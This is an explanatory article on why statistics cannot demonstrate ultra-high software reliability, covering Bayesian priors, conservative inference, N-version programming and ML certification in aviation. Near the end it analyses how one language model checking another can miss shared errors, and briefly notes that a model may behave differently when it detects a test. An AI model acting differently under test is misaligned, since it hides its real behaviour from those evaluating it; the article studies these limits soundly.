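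The critics also complain that nobody knows how much reliability a good process delivers. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who has no prior opinion of a development method and learns that all n products previously built with it met their reliability target. The assessor should then expect the next product to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that leaves a 1-in-12 chance that the next product falls short. In practice the assessor rarely even knows whether the earlier products met the target. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry, with two more decades of experience, still did not collect basic evidence, such as how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

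Some defenders of DO-178 cite Littlewood and Strigini's work to argue that regulators were right to certify software without demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours, since nobody can demonstrate that rate. Other engineers distrust the current standards but also oppose assigning probabilities to design faults, which they think wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply to both groups that any claim that one set of practices is safer than another is a claim about how often accidents will happen, and so involves probabilities even if nobody states them. If the calculation gives little reason for confidence in a new flight control system, they think regulators and the public should know.

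They would rather have designers build aircraft and plants that do not depend on extreme software reliability. Where that is impossible, society could openly accept a less stringent requirement, at least for a system's first years in service. They think such a political decision about acceptable risk is better than claiming more than the technical evidence can prove. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes as tools improve. For example, cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible since 1993, which shifts the doubt toward whether the simulation and the checking of its results are trustworthy.

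### Machine-learned components

Any support the service record gives DO-178 comes from programs that people wrote line by line. A machine-learned component, such as a network that finds the runway in a camera image, learns its behavior from data, so an engineer cannot point to the lines of code that implement a given requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning accordingly states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

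SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a draft standard that covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. The draft also goes no higher than level C, so manufacturers could not use it for software whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee says it set this limit because the technology is new.

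Testing becomes practical at roughly the FAA's limit for major failure conditions, one in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies running at once could complete in about four months. Demonstrating the limit for hazardous conditions would take the same copies 34 years.

SAE International and EUROCAE call their approach performance-based because they treat safety in machine learning as meeting agreed performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. This brings back the numerical error rates that DO-178 leaves out, and developers must show from a limited set of data that the error rate is below the threshold. A low error rate per image can also mean frequent errors in flight. A test on 30,000 representative images with no errors would demonstrate that a runway detector errs on at most 1 image in 10,000, but at 10 images a second,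 that rate would produce about 3.6 errors an hour. If each error counted as a major failure, the permitted rate would be about 1 in 3.6 billion images. The rest of the system therefore has to catch or tolerate almost all of the errors, and much of the safety case depends on how well it does so.

The draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot at SAE, which ended in April 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of the end of December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

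EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is writing rules in parallel, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency's first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). It includes both supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from unlabelled ones. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its replies by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In June the agency also extended its concept paper, an earlier and less formal step, to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may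 be remote or absent.

The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The FAA (2024) told its research advisers that the plan's principles include working incrementally and using existing regulation as much as possible.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) goes beyond level C, with a level A runway alignment system as its test case. It uses the Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178 under which a manufacturer argues that the intended behavior is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Such an argument can cover design decisions that no test would reveal, but a statistical demonstration would still take 3 billion hours.

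## How much prior belief has to supply

Nobody can run flight software for 3 billion hours before certifying it, but an assessor may have other reasons to trust it. The developers may have a good track record, the program may be simple, and someone may have proved parts of it correct. Bayesian statistics can combine such reasons with a test record. The assessor describes how plausible each failure rate seems before the test (the prior), and Bayes' theorem uses the record to revise that description (the posterior). The calculation shows how much of the final confidence came from the test and how much from the prior.

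### Updating a belief about the failure rate

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The plausibility of each rate is proportional to

rate^(a − 1) × exp(−b × rate)

and the expected rate is a/b. Bayes' theorem multiplies this curve by the probability that each rate would have produced the record. For x failures in t0 hours, that probability is proportional to rate^x × exp(−rate × t0). The product is another gamma curve, with a + x in place of a and b + t0 in place of b. The prior therefore acts like an earlier test with a failures in b hours, and the update adds the new failures and hours to the old ones. An assessor who starts with a = 1 and b = 1,000 expects one failure in 1,000 hours. After 9,000 clean hours, the same assessor expects one in 10,000.

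Averaging over the posterior gives the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing:

R(t) = ((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

An assessor with no opinion might try to set a and b close to zero, so that the data count for almost everything. This breaks down for a clean record, because the total under the resulting curve is infinite and it yields no probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini instead treat all rates as equally plausible, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes

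R(t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

After t0 hours without a failure, the chance of another t0 hours without one is one half. The chance of running ten times as long again without a failure is 1 in 11, and the chance of running a further tenth as long is 91%, so an operator who widens a system's use in stages can be confident only of stages much shorter than the failure-free operation so far. This assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect a median time to failure of a billion hours.

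The flat prior also reproduces the rule of three, since it leaves a 5% probability that the rate exceeds 3/t0. Littlewood and Strigini admit the prior is unrealistic, because assessors nearly always know something about how a program was developed. But they find that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree within a factor of ten unless the assessor's prior beliefs are extremely strong.

### A million hours from a thousand

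Suppose that the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. The ignorant assessor gives it a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An assessor who reaches 50% must have started with values of a and b that satisfy

((b + 1,000) / (b + 1,001,000))^a = 0.5

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what two such assessors would have believed before the test. The last row of this table applies their formula to a third assessor.

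| a | b | Chance of a million clean hours, before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 332,333 | 49.9% | 50% |
| 0.11 | 837 | 45.8% | 50% |
| 0.1004 | 4.9 | 29% | 50% |

In the first two rows, the test hardly matters, because the assessor who believes in a million-hour system at the end already believed in one at the start. This is Littlewood and Strigini's main point. The assessor in the last row learns more because their prior is divided, with a 31% chance that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour and a 38% chance that it is above one in 1,000. A thousand hours without a failure cut the chance of the high rate to about 2%. Tests are most informative for someone unsure whether a program is excellent or poor, because a poor program soon fails. But even this assessor began with a 29% chance of something that no test of feasible length could show.

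Littlewood and Strigini insist that priors this strong need a scientific foundation, and one candidate is the record of the development method. After n successes in a row, the success-run formula puts the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 99% after 98 successes. The formula comes from the same kind of reasoning as the 50:50 rule. The assessor treats every success probability p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at the start, weights each by p^n, the chance of n successes in a row at that p, and takes the average.

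The formula assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Nobody has a way to measure this similarity.

The result for the method can then serve as the prior for testing the product, so after ten earlier successes, the probability that the product misses its target is 1 in 12 before the test starts. If products that miss their target fail about once in 1,000 hours, 10,000 hours without failure remove practically all of this doubt. If they fail once in a million hours, they have a 99% chance of passing the same test, and the doubt stays at about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining the evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

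### The possibility of perfection

A gamma prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero, but an assessor may reasonably think that a particular program has no design faults. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 50% chance that a program has no faults, and that otherwise it fails on average once in 1,000 trials. A fault-free program is certain to pass 3,000 trials, while a faulty one has a 5% chance. If the program passes, the probability that it has no faults rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. The chance that it will survive another million trials is also about 95%. An assessor who started from ignorance would put that chance at 0.3%.

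Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that evidence of good engineering practice should be used to support a claim that a program has no faults. Developers follow such practices to avoid mistakes, find them and prove that none remain, so success directly supports that claim, but not a claim that the program fails once in a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini call the probability that a program has no faults its probability of perfection. This probability is especially useful for systems with long service lives, because the chance of failure can never exceed the chance that the program has a fault, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that people rarely explicitly combine reasoning about correctness with reasoning about failure probabilities, and propose a Bayesian way to do so.

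Simplicity and proof are the usual grounds for such a belief. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined an expert who reasons that a system with a simple job, a simple design and some formally verified parts may be completely free of faults. They expect real experts to be more comfortable with this than with claiming that a complex program certainly has faults but will almost never fail. The argument suits small programs, such as a simple backup to a more complicated system.

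The even-odds example can go wrong in two places, one of which is the assumption that a faulty program fails once in 1,000 trials. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, call the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault its testability. If testability is one in a million, 3,000 clean trials raise the probability of perfection only from 50% to 50.07%. The many rarely triggered faults that Adams found in IBM's systems suggest that low testability is common.

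The other weak point is the initial 50%. Littlewood and Strigini note that people make mistakes in proofs, and so can the software that produces them. An assessor who discovers that a proof is wrong learns nothing from this about how often the program fails. A more fundamental limitation is that even a correct proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If the specification leaves out a situation that occurs in real use, a program can satisfy the proof and still fail. Bridge engineers allow for the gap between model and reality by adding strength, but software has no equivalent margin. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problem yet.

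Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing the probability on the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor would then lower that figure somewhat. They also recognize that even a long history cannot distinguish a system with no faults from one whose faults very rarely cause failures.

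### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most assessors cannot defend a complete prior. They may be able to justify being 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but not a full probability distribution for that rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a distribution for convenience adds beliefs that the assessor does not hold. A record with many failures would outweigh these added beliefs, but with few or no failures the conclusion can depend heavily on them.

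Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the prior beliefs that the assessor can defend. In the version Bishop and colleagues developed, the assessor claims that the probability of failure on demand is below y and gives a probability x that this claim is false. Many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts all the belief in the claim at y itself and all the doubt on a system that fails every time. The expected probability of failure is then

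x + y − xy

The safe figure for the probability of failure is always larger than the expert's doubt that the true probability is below the claimed bound. An expert who wants to use 1 in 1,000 as the safe figure has to be 99.91% sure that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000.

Testing greatly lowers the safe figure, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one demand. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the probability of failure is below 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The safe figure before testing is 0.010495. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst prior puts the 1% doubt at a failure probability of about 1 in 50, which is high enough to raise the safe figure but low enough that the system could still have passed. The safe figure falls to 0.000573, only 15% above the original claim.

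But more testing can never bring the safe figure below 0.0005, because nothing the expert has said rules out a system with exactly that failure probability. Bishop and colleagues accept that real experts would find this too pessimistic after a very long record without failures. They remove the limit by letting the expert also state a probability that the system is perfect. If that probability is one half, 3,000 demands without a failure bring the safe figure down to about 1 in 11,000.

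Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, with the US human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the claim to support. Their assessor is 90% sure that the cars already meet an engineering goal 100 times better than that. Let θ be this prior confidence, p the rate to be claimed and ε the goal. The worst prior puts θ exactly at the goal and the rest only just above the claim. Each clean mile then multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by about exp(p − ε). For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes

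miles = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With θ = 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and need only roughly double, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With θ = 10%, they start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million. The classical rule of three, which uses no prior, requires 275 million, about the same as the conservative method with θ = 49%. No number of miles can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, and claims only slightly weaker than the goal take far more miles than the classical method requires.

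The worst prior also depends on what is being predicted. An assessor who wants the chance of surviving many future demands cannot multiply out the safe figure for one demand, because a different prior may be worse for the longer period. Zhao and colleagues found that reusing the worst-case prior from another question leads to overly optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general solution for survival over any number of future demands. Under their formula, the assessor with 90% prior confidence and 69 million miles without a death can claim at least a 97% chance of another 69 million without one. The 50:50 rule would give 50%. But the prior belief alone, before any driving, already guaranteed at least 89%.

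A failure can reduce confidence far more than a clean record increases it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor is 90% sure that the monitor meets its goal and, after a long clean record, has reached 95% confidence in a weaker bound when the monitor fails once.

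If the assessor knows the type of failure and has stated only a minimum for the overall failure probability, confidence drops to zero and no further clean record can restore it. Under the worst prior, a good monitor would never fail in that way, so the single failure proves that this one is bad. An assessor who can justify a minimum for each type of failure can regain confidence. After 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, this takes about 10 trillion more clean decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as for an assessor who recorded the failure but not its type. The less informed assessor is more optimistic, even though both use a method meant to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

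### Can judgment fill the gap?

Conservative Bayesian inference makes the assessor's judgment explicit but does not justify it. In the self-driving example, the belief that the cars are probably 100 times safer than human drivers comes entirely from the assessor.

Zhao and colleagues think that such a belief can be legitimate if it rests on a safety subsystem that only has to stop the vehicle, because that subsystem could do without machine learning and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

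Salako and Muhammad add that established procedures exist for turning expert judgment into probabilities. An interviewer may present experts with scenarios of success and failure and ask how surprised they would be by each. NUREG-1150, a US study of nuclear reactor risks, used formal procedures of this kind for quantities with too little data. Such procedures make judgments easier to check and less prone to bias, but they cannot identify a single correct prior. Salako and Muhammad therefore advise assessors to try every value they could defend and see whether the conclusion changes. In the self-driving example, it changes from 69 million miles to 476 million.

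Skeptics doubt that anyone's judgment is this good. Littlewood and Strigini write that software engineering has a history of strong claims for particular methods, usually with little evidence behind them. Bishop and colleagues note that people are very poor at estimating probabilities in the tails of a distribution. They also report that when the assessors of Sizewell B settled on a claim of 1 in 1,000, it was unclear how confident the assessors were in it or how confident the regulator needed to be. A study group that later advised the British government discussed requiring operators to be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", but regulators had not adopted the idea when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

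Statistical testing after the reactor was licensed supported the figure of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence, so the experts' judgment held up at a level of reliability that tests could check. Defenders of judgment in aviation need it to hold up at levels too high to test. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a flight control program meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the program then runs for 10,000 hours without one. If each hour counts as a demand, the method of Bishop and colleagues gives a conservative estimate of the chance of failure of about 1 in 250,000 per hour, almost 4,000 times the limit.

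To bring the safe figure down to twice the limit, the assessor would have to be 99.997% sure before the test that the program meets the limit. By the success-run formula, justifying that much confidence from a track record alone would take about 37,000 earlier products that all met the limit. Even after a million hours without a failure, the assessor would need to have started 99.7% sure, which would take about 370 such products. The method is pessimistic because it puts all of the doubt at the most damaging failure rate. An assessor with good evidence about how programs fail could defend a milder prior, but that evidence would need the same scrutiny as the original belief.

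Part of the disagreement can be tested by experiment. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose to test a theory of certification. Under this theory, following a standard justifies some level of confidence that software has no faults, and that confidence supports a conservative prediction of operation without failure. Service records are a poor test of the theory, because nobody expects software of this quality to fail in operation.

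## Why duplicate systems do not escape the limit

Copies of a program share the same design faults, but programs written by different people might not. In N-version programming, N separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter picks the majority answer. A system with three versions gives the right answer as long as no more than one version fails on the same input. Engineers already protected aircraft computers against worn-out parts this way, with processors in separate boxes on separate power supplies. If redundancy worked equally well against design faults, they could combine programs that are easy to test into a system whose reliability is too high to confirm by testing.

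### The appeal of independence

Two versions fail independently if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If they fail independently, each pair would fail together once in a trillion executions, and there are three pairs, so the system would fail about 3 times in a trillion. At one execution a second, that is about a 1 in 93 million chance of failure per hour. To show that a single version meets the one-in-a-million rate, a tester would need 3 million executions without a failure, which would take 35 days at the same speed.

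But if the three versions failed on exactly the same inputs, voting would not help. The system would have a 0.36% chance of failing in an hour, over 300,000 times higher. Testing each version separately would give the same results in both cases.

Without the assumption of independence, the system's failure probability is

P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

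The last term corrects for triple failures, which the first three terms count three times. Each joint probability enters the formula without being multiplied by another small number. Any joint failure of two versions is a system failure, so a system that fails less than once in a billion executions needs every pair to fail together less often than that. Showing this takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely. Butler and Finelli allow that someone may find a way to rewrite the formula in terms of quantities testers can measure, but they see no sign of one.

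A long test can also wrongly suggest that two versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures really occur once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, there is still a 92% chance that a 100-year test will include none. A tester who took that result as proof of independence would put the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour. By the rule of three, 100 years without a joint failure only shows that the rate is below about 1 in 290,000 per hour.

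### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on programs that failed often enough to measure. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

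The programs were good by the standards of such experiments. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, only about 126 inputs would be expected to cause more than one failure, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

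Some pairs were far worse than the average. Version 8 failed on 323 of the million inputs. Version 20, from the other university, failed on all 323, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Students who had never met made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

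### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said it measured a casual classroom exercise and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, with rules that isolate the teams and protocols for how they communicate. The critics also pointed to their own experiment with six versions in six programming languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

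In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that counting identical faults is the wrong way to test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through quite different mistakes. They add that the UCLA group had published no failure rates from which anyone could test independence, and that the UCLA specification dictated algorithms and intermediate results in such detail that the versions had little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then ran 20 versions, written by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

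The critics had better evidence for their claim that extra versions help. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three versions failed on average on 1 input in 25,000, compared with about 1 in 1,400 for single versions. That is an 18-fold improvement, though independent failures would have given about 1 in 900,000. In the NASA experiment the improvement was 30-fold. Knight and Leveson say that they never argued against using the method, only against relying on it for ultra-high reliability. They also note that hardly anyone had checked whether spending the same money on better testing or proofs would improve reliability more.

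Even if the UCLA side had won the argument, that would not have settled whether failures are independent in flight software. Butler and Finelli point out that an experiment can test independence only if joint failures are frequent enough to see, which limits it to systems of low or moderate reliability. Such an experiment can show that the assumption is wrong for those systems, but not that it is right for a system that fails once in a billion hours.

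### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate work does not lead to separate failures. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. Each input has a difficulty, which is the proportion of these programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two of them are picked at random, the chance that both programs fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this is

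P(both fail) = p² + variance of the difficulty

where p is the average failure probability of one version. The two versions fail independently on average only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unlikely in most applications.

Duplicate systems are like two coins tossed together in one of two places. In the first place, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in the second, 60%. If the place is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because seeing one tail makes it more likely that the coins are in the second place.

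The effect is much larger when most inputs are easy. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, every programmer handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and between 1% and 10% of programmers fail on each of the rest. A single version fails once in 5,000 inputs. Two versions fail together about once in 167,000, almost 150 times as often as independence predicts. A voted system needs 17 versions, instead of the five that independence implies, to get its failure probability below one in a billion. Eckhardt and Lee used hypothetical failure rates because nobody had measured real ones. They also show that if more than half of all programmers fail on certain inputs, adding versions can make the system worse, because the majority is then usually wrong on those inputs.

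Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions developed by two different methods, A and B. The chance of a joint failure is then

P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the methods fail together less often than independence predicts. This gives developers a good reason to make the methods as different as possible, but it does not help an assessor much, because estimating a tiny covariance again requires observing very rare joint failures.

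### A complex system with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around part of the problem. They consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A has many functions and is too complex to be free of faults. Channel B does only the essential job and is simple enough that it may be perfect. They had in mind Sizewell B, where a software-based protection system with about 100,000 lines of code works alongside a much simpler hard-wired one.

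Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that a faulty B fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so a failure of A on a particularly hard demand does not make a fault in B any more likely. The two numbers can therefore be multiplied:

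P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The same step does not work if pB is B's probability of failure on demand, because a hard demand can make both channels fail at once.

An assessor does not know either number exactly, however, and may have linked doubts about them. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for all such shared causes and assuming that the system always fails if one is present. The safe figure is then approximately

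C + pA × pB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, in line with the limit that UK nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes of failure. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, sets both pA and pB to 1 in 1,000 and gets 1.1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 91,000. The table shows how the result changes with pB and C if pA stays at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance that B is imperfect | C | Safe figure |
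|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910,000 |

Once B is probably perfect, further work on it gains little unless the assessor can also justify a smaller C. Littlewood and Rushby think a C of 1 in 10 million could be plausible for a system whose channels share almost nothing, but they prefer the more cautious value.

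The method needs about 3,000 failure-free demands to support the figure for A, while showing a failure probability of 1 in 91,000 for the whole system by testing alone would take 273,000. The rest of the confidence comes from the belief that B is perfect. By the success-run formula, justifying that belief from a track record alone would take 998 earlier fault-free channels of the same kind.

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the argument to systems that run continuously, such as flight controls, where the failure is a missed deadline. If channel A misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours and the chance that B is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is one in a million hours. That is 1,000 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, before adding anything for shared causes. Even if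 A missed only one deadline in 10,000 hours, the assessor would need to be 99.999% sure that B is perfect to meet the limit.

Diverse software has a good service record. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight control systems have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where the designers used diversity. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, and that software had no diverse backup. But it is hard to calculate the reliability achieved from such records.

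### Language models that check each other

Writing N versions of a program used to cost roughly N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. But cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent. If one model writes all of them, they resemble programs drawn from a single group of programmers in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and every version is more likely to fail on inputs that the model tends to get wrong. Versions from different models are closer to Littlewood and Miller's case, and the gain in reliability depends on how much the models tend to fail on the same inputs.

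The same reasoning applies when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 answer in 1,000, and a second model misses 1% of the errors that testers plant. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 1 answer in 100,000 contains an undetected error. But suppose half of the first model's real errors come from a misconception that the second model shares, and the second model misses all of them. Then about 1 answer in 2,000 contains an undetected error, 50 times as many. The 1% figure was misleading because the planted errors were not the errors that the first model makes.

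Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who design tests are likely to overlook the same things as the people who write the programs.

A developer who wants to rely on a pair of models has to run both on the same tasks and count how often the first makes an error and the second misses it. The correct answers must come from another source, because the models can agree on the same wrong answer. Showing at 95% confidence that undetected errors occur in fewer than 1 answer in 100,000 would take 300,000 tasks with no undetected errors, the same number needed to show that a single model has an error rate that low.

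Littlewood and Rushby's argument favors a different kind of checker. A short program that blocks any payment above a fixed limit may well be perfect at that job, whatever mistakes the model requesting the payments makes. The probability that the program is imperfect can be multiplied by the model's error rate, but only for the errors the program is designed to stop. It would not stop a payment below the limit to the wrong person.

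## Tests unlike real use, dependent trials and unrecorded failures

A developer who runs a model and its checker on 300,000 tasks without an undetected error can claim an error rate below 1 in 100,000 only if the tasks resemble those the models will handle in use, each task adds new evidence, and someone notices any error that occurs. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets the same three conditions for systems that act on demand. If a condition does not hold, the tester can often calculate how much weaker the claim becomes.

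### Situations missing from the tests

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 customers at a ticket machine pays with a foreign card, and the testers only ever used local ones. The machine may accept every foreign card or reject every one, and the test record would look the same either way. The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the machine fails all of these customers. If a share w of real use consists of untested situations, and n clean trials cover the rest, the 95% bound on the overall failure rate is about

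w + (1 − w) × 3/n

More testing shrinks only the second term, so the bound never falls below w.

| Clean trials | Bound if the tests cover everything | Bound if 1 in 1,000 uses is of an untested kind |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |

Going from 3,000 trials to 300,000 only halves the bound. A tester who can argue that the machine would reject at most a tenth of foreign cards may use w/10 in place of w, but the test record can't support that argument. Without such an argument, tests could support the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures only if the situations missing from them made up less than one flight hour in a billion. If an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test, almost all of its real use may be untested.

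Testers may also cover every situation but in the wrong proportions. A reactor protection system has to respond to many kinds of plant incident, each with its own frequency. The UK nuclear regulator required independent checks on Sizewell B's protection system, including 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound that holds even when the tests have the wrong proportions. If each kind of demand makes up a share p of real use and the system passed k tests of that kind, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is at most about 3 times the largest p/k.

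In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests on five kinds of demand in the expected proportions, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. The rarest kind is expected to make up 0.2% of demands, so it gets six tests. If it turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, the bound rises 40-fold, to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind, a 10% increase in testing, would have held the bound to about 1 in 450. Adding 300 tests of every kind would have kept it at 1 in 1,000, as long as no kind's share of real demands exceeded its expected share by more than 10 percentage points.

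### Estimating the operational profile

Strigini and Littlewood's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency's suppliers, explains how to construct an operational profile. The tester lists everything that can affect the program, including the timing of its inputs, its stored data and the load on the computer. The tester decides whether a trial is a single input or a whole mission, and gives each possible trial a probability. For a program that weighs parts on an assembly line, a bell curve may be enough. In other cases, the tester can divide the inputs into groups and estimate the share of each, replay recorded inputs, or simulate the process that produces them.

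The probabilities in a profile have to cover combinations of conditions, because a profile with the right share of night landings and the right share of landings on icy runways can still have the wrong share of night landings on icy runways. John Musa, who collected failure data at Bell Labs, estimated that preparing a profile takes about two person-months on average for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code.

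Engineers can often judge how often an industrial plant will need each function. Predictions are less reliable for programs that people use directly, because users find unforeseen uses for them. Adding a feature can also change how often people use the old ones. A usage profile for the average user may not match any real user, and real users may see quite different failure rates.

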